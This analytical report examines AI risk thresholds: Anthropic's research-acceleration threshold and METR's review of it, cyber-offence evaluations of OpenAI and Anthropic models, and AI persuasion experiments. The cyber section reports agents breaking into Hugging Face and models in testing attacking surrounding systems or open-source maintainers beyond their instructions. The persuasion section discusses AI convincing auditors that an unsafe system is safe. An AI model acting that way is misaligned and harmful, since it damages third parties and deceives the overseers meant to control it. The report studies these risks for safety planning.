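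General AGI could come before automated AI research if AGI is defined loosely. AI could meet Metaculus' easier definition by passing four tests, none of which requires it to improve on existing AI. OpenAI's charter definition is more demanding, but it covers only "most" economically valuable work. Research judgement may be among the last abilities that AI acquires. It is hard to train because good and bad decisions can take months to tell apart, and a Redwood Research author doubts that it transfers well between fields. AI might then do most office jobs, which have plenty of examples to learn from and quicker feedback, while people still chose what to research. Physical work would remain a barrier to meeting the charter definition.

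The two milestones could also arrive at about the same time because they require similar abilities. AI that could replace every remote researcher at an AI company would have to write, plan, manage projects and learn unfamiliar subjects, and it would probably be able to do most other remote jobs with little further training. But AI abilities are uneven. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) write in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that leading models reach expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. An automated AI researcher with such gaps might still not meet a definition of general AGI that covers every occupation.

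Even if AI research is fully automated before general AGI arrives, the lead may be too short to help. Cotra guesses that AI research will go from parity to supremacy within a year, and Eth and Davidson think dramatically better AI could follow full automation within months. Someone who needed 16 months would have to act on an earlier sign, such as a measured rise in the pace of research or a falling share of tasks that need human help. Those signs are available now, but they are easier to dispute than the replacement of a whole research staff.

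Governments and companies could also deliberately change which comes first. Amodei has proposed limits on using AI to build more capable AI, and in August OpenAI restricted its research with Astra to more secure environments. If companies limited AI's part in their research but kept selling it for other work, AI might match people at most office jobs while humans still did much of the AI research. General AGI would then come first, and people would have more time to respond because AI would not yet be speeding up its own development as much.

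## Whether a threshold is noticed when it is crossed

Anthropic has turned one of the earlier signs of danger, a measured rise in the pace of its own research, into a formal threshold. In August 2026 the company said it had not met this threshold, and in November it said it had. METR was checking the evidence for much of that time. The dated documents that Anthropic and METR published can be used to estimate the delay between crossing the threshold and recognizing it.

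### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The version that took effect in July 2026 includes an *acceleration threshold*, the level at which AI has sped up the company's own development enough to require stronger safeguards. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways in which Anthropic can meet it. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other concerns pace. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects that its AI will improve as much in one year as it would have in two years at the baseline rate. Three conditions apply:

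- The new pace has to be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

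Anthropic notes in the policy that doubling the pace of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra estimates that productivity would have to far more than double to double the pace. The words "observe or expect" also let the company treat the threshold as met based on a forecast, before any finished model has shown the doubling. This works like the buffer Karnofsky recommends.

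### February to October

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report assessing the dangers of its own models. It argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed the argument in May and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

Its main complaint was about a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate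 all of it, which the doubling test in the July policy covers.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* added that Anthropic had relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. So Anthropic was already looking for acceleration in February, but outsiders could not see what it had found.

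Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company said its leading indicators, measures that should change before finished models do, pointed to a speed-up "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that progress sped up in 2025 for reasons other than AI, but thought its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace since then. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. The rud.is post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes noticeably less conviction in that rating than before, because Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to show further improvement.

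In September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its test results. In it, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which was not enough to establish a doubling but did not rule one out.

The next statement came in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors that American companies must file before offering shares to the public. Zinner compared its successive versions. In the original, filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened. In an amendment on 2 November, it said that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold.

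### METR's assessment

METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic showed them training metrics, computing power figures, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

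Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. The main evidence they could publish was that scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

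METR was confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute had not produced this result. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted so long. On METR's figures, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). That is still compatible with the policy, which requires only that automation account for a substantial part of the doubling.

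Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, staff using the company's best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered them with little effort and faster individuals do not make a whole company equally faster. Staff also told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

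METR looked for bottlenecks that might stop further progress over the next 12 months. It found no significant ones in algorithms, data, or the computing power for training and experiments. But its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in this conclusion.

Readers can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Even with everything Anthropic had shared, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine evidence that had several plausible interpretations.

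On the same day, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already "crossed their early warning threshold". Zinner identifies this as the doubling threshold in Anthropic's policy. METR compared the public report with a private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private figures. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

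### From "may imminently meet" to "have met"

Cotra went further on 6 November, comparing the published assessment with Anthropic's policy and concluding that the company had already crossed the threshold. This was her own opinion, not METR's. She based it on Anthropic's scores rising almost twice as fast as before and on METR's view that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

This reading has two weak points. METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns progress in capabilities as a whole. METR also compared the recent pace with the average over an earlier period, while the policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress. The reading may still hold, because the policy also allows Anthropic to rely on what it expects. If progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate and still accelerating, Anthropic would need to forecast only a modest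 further increase to reach 2.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, had replied to METR the day before. In the post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes at length, he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would have revealed commercially sensitive information and helped other companies go faster, making the risks worse. He did not say whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, but promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy.

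Five days later, Anthropic amended its filing again. Zinner quotes the new wording, which says the company had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Anthropic said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current models. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

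The day before, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, because the card covers one model and the filing covers the expected direction of the company's research. But someone who read only the system card would have got the opposite impression. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

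At the end of November, Amodei commented on the other route to the threshold, in which AI replaces Anthropic's whole research staff. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he wrote that AI could not yet create its own successor but might soon be able to.

### How long recognition took

Nobody knows when Anthropic crossed the threshold, so the length of the delay is uncertain. If it had crossed by 15 July, which METR thinks plausible, at least 118 days passed before Anthropic said so on 10 November. If it crossed in mid-October, the delay was less than four weeks. If the models themselves have not yet shown a doubling, Anthropic recognised the threshold early, because it acted on a forecast.

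Four months is therefore a reasonable upper estimate of the delay in this case. It is also the delay used in the earlier example of the timing condition, where the response took another 12 months. If the pace had doubled by July, Anthropic made about eight months' worth of progress, at the old rate, in the four months before it acknowledged the speedup.

Recognising the acceleration took longer than recognising that it had passed a particular level. METR's trend turns upwards in October 2025. Ten months later, in August 2026, Anthropic said that the faster pace had continued and that AI was a key factor. METR published its estimate in the thirteenth month. Some of the delay was unavoidable because a trend takes time to show, but people who had agreed to act at the first clear sign of acceleration would have started about a year after it began.

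An independent check takes months too. METR's assessment took 85 days from start to publication, and McCandlish says Anthropic had begun arranging it earlier in the year. METR published its review of the February report about three months after that report. If a government required such a check before accepting that a company had crossed a threshold, the check alone could account for most of a four-month recognition delay.

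This is close to the best case, because Anthropic had a written threshold, had been monitoring itself for acceleration, and invited outsiders to examine its data. A company that had done none of this might take much longer, or never say anything.

### The virology forecast

Experts can also fail to see that a milestone is close. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity, along with a group of superforecasters, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic. One milestone in the survey was AI matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI reached milestones such as this one.

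Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. By the time the institute published its study, tests had shown that OpenAI's o3 already matched them. A 12-month programme of safeguards timed to finish by the experts' date would have started in 2029 or later, about four years after AI reached the milestone.

The result does not show that the danger had begun in 2025, because answering written questions about a failed experiment is easier than carrying out the experiment, and a model could be a good adviser without enabling a novice to make a virus. But the experts had linked this milestone to a fivefold increase in risk. Once AI had met it, anyone arguing that the increase did not apply had to explain why the test was a poor measure, and settling that argument also takes time.

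The case also shows how a narrow milestone can help people notice a crossing sooner. The virology test compares a model's score with a fixed human score, so running it on a new model quickly shows whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's doubling threshold measures a rate of change, which nobody can establish from one model. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were badly wrong about the date, but someone could correct the error as soon as they ran the test.

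Forecasters of AI research have made similar mistakes. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Their surprise surprised Zvi, since Anthropic had already estimated a factor of at least 1.5 in its September system card. People who think a milestone is far away have less reason to look for it, and may require stronger evidence that it has arrived.

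### Why people recognise narrow milestones late

A narrow milestone is still open to argument if people have to agree on a baseline. METR thinks Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and put the recent trend at about 29 points a year on Anthropic's index. That is 1.9 times the earlier rate, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If Anthropic's fastest sustained progress without AI had instead been 20 points a year, the threshold would be 40, and the current pace would be only 1.45 times the baseline.

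The acceleration in late 2025 makes this problem harder, because Anthropic and METR both think non-AI causes played a large role in it. If Anthropic counts those months as progress made without much help from AI, the baseline rises. Otherwise, it has to estimate what would have happened without AI, which no measurement can settle.

The measures are also noisy, as the range of published estimates shows.

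| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private version of that report | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |
| METR's main benchmark estimate, November | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same benchmarks under different methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
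| The same benchmarks with other companies' models included | 1.4 |

Lorica reports the last two rows. The threshold of 2 is inside both the confidence interval and the wider range, so an analyst can place Anthropic above or below it by making a different reasonable choice.

More data would narrow the range, but the company gets data only as fast as it trains models. If the trend speeds up from 15 to 29 points a year, the new path is only about 1.2 points above the old one after one month and 3.5 after three. According to dprkay, two Anthropic models with the same date can differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points, and he takes them to be versions of one underlying model. The new path takes about six weeks to get that far ahead, and a company needs several models to tell a faster trend from one unusually good result.

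dprkay thinks the data also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic built its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller change in slope is harder to rule out. It would mean that part of the past year's gain will not repeat, which matters because Anthropic's policy requires judging whether the trend is likely to bring still more acceleration.

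Tests also become less useful as models improve. In a 20 November update on its evaluations of publicly available models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR concluded that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. METR accepts that AECI has the bias towards easily checked tasks that Naam criticises in other benchmarks. It also thinks that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, so the index could err in either direction.

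When tests saturate, companies turn to surveys, which are even less reliable. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported that AI tools had made them work three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. An earlier claim held that Mythos had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that Mythos was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. There are good reasons to distrust such reports, but someone who does may dismiss a true one.

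Another cause of delay is that the company assesses itself. Anthropic wrote the threshold, holds the data and decides whether it has met the conditions. Meeting them commits it to stronger safeguards. It made its determination nine days before its shares began trading. A company in that position might prefer to wait for better evidence. But it also faced legal risk if it misled investors, which may be one reason the filing was more candid than the August report. The published documents don't show whether either consideration affected the decision.

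METR gave the public a partial check on that judgement. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access to their models. But Anthropic's final determination relies on expectations, and METR says it could not share forecasts for future models. The filing also doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. The clause that helped Anthropic recognise the threshold earlier therefore also made the crossing harder for anyone else to confirm.

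Unreleased models create the largest gap between what insiders and outsiders can see. METR's data included three that Anthropic had trained between July and October, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Zvi writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He thinks that explanation fails once the internal models are included. The newest internal models also account for the rise from the 1.7 in Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card to METR's 1.9.

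A general AGI milestone has the same problem, since a company could keep an AGI for its own use. This matters especially for automated research, because outsiders may not see a model until months after it has begun to speed up a company's work, if they see it at all. Anthropic has promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and McCandlish cited METR's assessment as an example of why embedding evaluators is a good idea. Evaluators who already knew the data would not need 11 weeks to learn it, but they would still have to wait for enough new models to show a change in the trend.

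## Cyber offence and persuasion as earlier warning signs

Anthropic and METR needed months of data and a disputed baseline to judge whether AI had sped up Anthropic's research. It is easier to test whether a model can break into a computer network, because testers can build a network and let the model attack it. Such tests suggest that AI became a serious hacking threat during 2026, while it still fell short of the stricter definitions of AGI. Researchers can also measure how far AI changes someone's mind in a conversation, and AI now does this better than expert humans. AI's effect on a country's politics is much harder to measure, so a persuasion trigger is harder to design.

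### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger levels for hacking ability, and neither depends on a model's other abilities. A model reaches the High level if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working on a larger scale. For example, it might automate whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or find and exploit useful software flaws automatically.

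A model can reach Critical in either of two ways. It might find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and build working attacks on them (zero-day exploits) without human help. Or it might plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

A High rating therefore means a model could enable many more of the attacks that already happen, and a Critical rating means it could enable unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, because the model could do damage from inside the company before release.

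The boundary between High and Critical is partly a matter of degree. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* explained High as the ability either to develop zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or to help substantially with complex, stealthy intrusions. The first ability is close to Critical. The remaining difference is that a Critical model works without human help, on many systems, and with flaws of every severity, so someone has to decide how many systems count as "many".

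OpenAI's models moved through these levels quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent three months later. In December OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

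On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It had tested Astra over the previous few days and come to this conclusion the night before. On 1 September, it named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026).

So OpenAI took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a firm rating, compared with perhaps four months for Anthropic's acceleration threshold.

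OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark that requires models to turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a web browser hardened against attack and took full control of a similarly hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

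Outside testing confirmed the jump in ability but didn't fully support the Critical label. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target and that Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Someone reading the Critical definition strictly could argue from those results that OpenAI applied the label too early. Outsiders can't settle the argument because OpenAI also relied on private benchmarks and is withholding the names of the products Astra broke into while they may still be vulnerable.

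### What the UK government's tests found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published a longer series of results. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, and the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

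AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the first simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, some of the improvement could be luck, since a newer version that was no better would still do at least this much better about 18 percent of the time. But the newer version also finished a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never completed it. A model can therefore become more dangerous between releases, and testing it only once could miss this.

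The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had given it access.

AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that the best models complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or a faster trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate estimate by the research firm Lyptus, which puts the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months, using tasks that models complete half the time.

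The doubling time matters a great deal for anyone choosing a trigger. Take the earlier example, in which people need 16 months to recognise a milestone and respond. If task length doubles every 8 months, it grows fourfold in that time. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows more than tenfold:

2^(16/4.7) ≈ 10.6

Suppose the danger begins when AI can reliably do 20-hour hacking tasks. The trigger would have to be set at five-hour tasks at the slower rate, and at tasks of just under two hours at the faster one. A five-hour trigger set in November 2025, using AISI's estimate at the time, would have been too late by February.

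These tests were also close to saturation. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task.

AISI therefore spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-protected network in which it did not deliberately plant any route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI announced on 1 December that two had solved it, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

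According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that it finished, and an unrelated fault cut short another. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released about two months later, succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful attack cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's forecasters made a mistake like the virologists' about a test they had designed themselves.

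Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several of the result's important limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Some standard Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. The fictional company had no cloud services and no staff, unlike almost any real one.

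Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AISI regards the results as a minimum. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI had never before seen models do original security research on their own.

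### Harm before the Critical label

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had not yet rated any model above High. OpenAI says Astra took no part. Anyone waiting for the Critical label would have been warned more than a month after the intrusion.

The break-in is evidence that harm can come before the Critical label, but it does not show that the Critical level is set too high. The damage fell far short of the severe harm that OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

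It depended on what the agents chose to do as well as on their skill. OpenAI later built a test from the hardest tasks in the same evaluation, with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 percent of attempts, while Astra, which is more capable and has a higher danger rating, never tried. Socket reports that in other testing Astra did attempt attacks on open-source software maintainers. Capability levels don't measure this risk, so a cyber trigger also needs a measure of how often models exceed their instructions.

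OpenAI's December warning came about seven months before the break-in, and the High label came about five months before it. Either could have been early enough for a company that only needed to tighten its own test environments. A response that needed 16 months would have required a trigger in March 2025. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, though Mythos Preview completed 73 percent of them a year later. So for the slowest responses, the warning would have had to come from AI's progress on beginner and intermediate tasks.

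Attackers outside the AI companies may soon have similar abilities. OpenAI can restrict what the public version of Astra will do, but it can't restrict models that other developers publish for anyone to download. AISI found that downloadable models released between January and September 2025 trailed the best models' hacking ability by 6 to 10 months, and the gap has since narrowed. Astra was released in September 2026, so with a gap of that size, downloadable models would match its hacking ability between March and July 2027. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI expects downloadable models may have comparable abilities in 2027. Hospitals, companies and public agencies therefore have perhaps half a year to prepare, much less than the 12 months allowed for a response in the earlier example.

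AI-assisted cyberattacks are already causing harm outside tests. The Jakarta Post reports that separate AI-assisted attacks recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. According to Engadget, some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered attack. It is unclear how much AI contributed, so these cases are weak evidence about what today's best models make possible.

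Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, and Haigh thinks organisations can protect themselves from AI attacks by urgently adopting existing tools and standards. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to strengthen defences without waiting for a milestone. The NCSC had been giving much the same advice before Zero Energy, so the trigger made that advice more urgent but did not produce a new plan.

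### AI against expert persuaders

Persuasion tests need human participants whose views can change. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (published June 2026, since revised).

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against the change in a control group that chatted with AI about something unrelated to politics.

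The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best of the skilled groups. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Another group qualified through a tournament of 1,154 people. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

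| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI shifted agreement by about 13 points on average. The coached debaters improved by one point, which could have been due to chance, after two four-hour sessions practising against the AI that beat them and reading what it would have written in their place. The researchers calculated AI's lead over these debaters within the second experiment alone. None of their 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the average for AI.

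AI's advantage seems to have come from the volume of text it produced. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted version. The number of claims predicted how persuasive each group was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could barely tell which persuaders had been inaccurate.

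In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had previously raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

These are good experiments, because the researchers registered their plans in advance and gave humans several advantages. But when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their policy conversations, AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

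### From one conversation to a society

An experiment like this measures what happens when someone agrees to discuss politics with a stranger for pay. It can't show how often such conversations would happen outside the study, or who would take part. People who never answer online surveys might react differently. Friends, doctors and local politicians may also be more persuasive than strangers, because their audience already trusts them.

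Reach matters as much as skill. A rough calculation makes this clear:

average lasting shift in a population ≈ share of people reached × lasting shift per person

If each conversation produces the measured lasting shift of 1.9 points, a campaign that held one with 5 percent of a country would move average agreement by about 0.1 points (0.05 × 1.9). Moving it by one point would require reaching more than half of the country (1 / 1.9 ≈ 0.53). Both estimates assume that nobody is using AI to argue the other side, which would cancel some of the effect.

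The calculation could also be far too low. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen an effect. They also point out that if rivals all depend on the same few models, the companies that build them could influence public debate by deciding which positions the models will argue for. The experiments provide little evidence about Kokotajlo's scenario, in which AI makes public debate more tribal, because they measured changes in individual opinions rather than in how people argue with each other.

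Kokotajlo also described a danger that doesn't require mass persuasion, in which an AI system only had to convince the authorities it was safe. A few officials or safety auditors are much easier to reach than half of a country. The experiments are more worrying for this scenario, because AI's lead over human persuaders was still 5.4 points among participants who knew relatively much about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew relatively little. But the more knowledgeable participants only knew more about a British policy question than others in the survey. They weren't professional auditors with time to check the claims.

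### Why OpenAI has no persuasion level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* included persuasion among the risks it tracked, and allowed the company to release a model only if it scored "medium" or below on those risks after safeguards. The April 2025 version removed persuasion, so a model could now be more persuasive than any human without reaching any of the framework's thresholds.

OpenAI said that persuasion risks did not meet the framework's criteria and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It addresses them through other means, such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning, investigating covert influence operations, and supporting laws on labelling AI-made content. These measures can reduce misuse of OpenAI's products, but none of them defines a capability level at which the company would have to take new action.

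OpenAI's framework tracks a risk only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible path to severe harm, and a way to test for abilities closely tied to that harm. The harm must also be severe by OpenAI's definition, out of reach without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Hacking fits these conditions well, since an attack on a power grid could cause billions of dollars of damage in a day. Persuasion is a poor fit because, although experiments can measure how persuasive a model is, nobody has shown how a given score translates into deaths or economic losses.

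The last condition is more debatable. A gradual loss of people's ability to govern AI would not be immediate, but it might be impossible to remedy. OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers deaths, injuries and financial losses, but not a political system losing its ability to correct its mistakes. Someone who worries mainly about Kokotajlo's scenario could reasonably conclude that the framework omits the harm they care about most.

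### What a persuasion trigger would have to measure

The simplest persuasion trigger would be AI outperforming expert humans in a written conversation, which it has already done. The median participant in the first two experiments had their conversation around November 2025, so AI was beating debate champions by about the end of that year. The public learned of it in June 2026, roughly seven months later. Anyone who had chosen this milestone would now have to change strategy, although nobody has shown that this ability has changed an election or weakened a government.

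A better trigger would measure the lasting effects of repeated contact, because a 13-point shift that mostly disappears is less dangerous than a 3-point shift that stays. It would also have to measure how many people have long conversations with AI that is trying to persuade them. Social media platforms, messaging services and AI companies hold most of that information, so outsiders would need access to it. Since campaigns compete, researchers would also have to test what happens when both sides use AI, and whether the side with the better model wins.

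The danger that an AI system persuades auditors and officials to approve something unsafe is easier to test. Researchers could ask professional evaluators to review a system with a known safety flaw, show only some of them an AI's arguments that it is safe, and compare approval rates. People could agree in advance on an unacceptable error rate. Persuasion tests would then be more like cyber offence tests, where testers know whether the attack succeeded.

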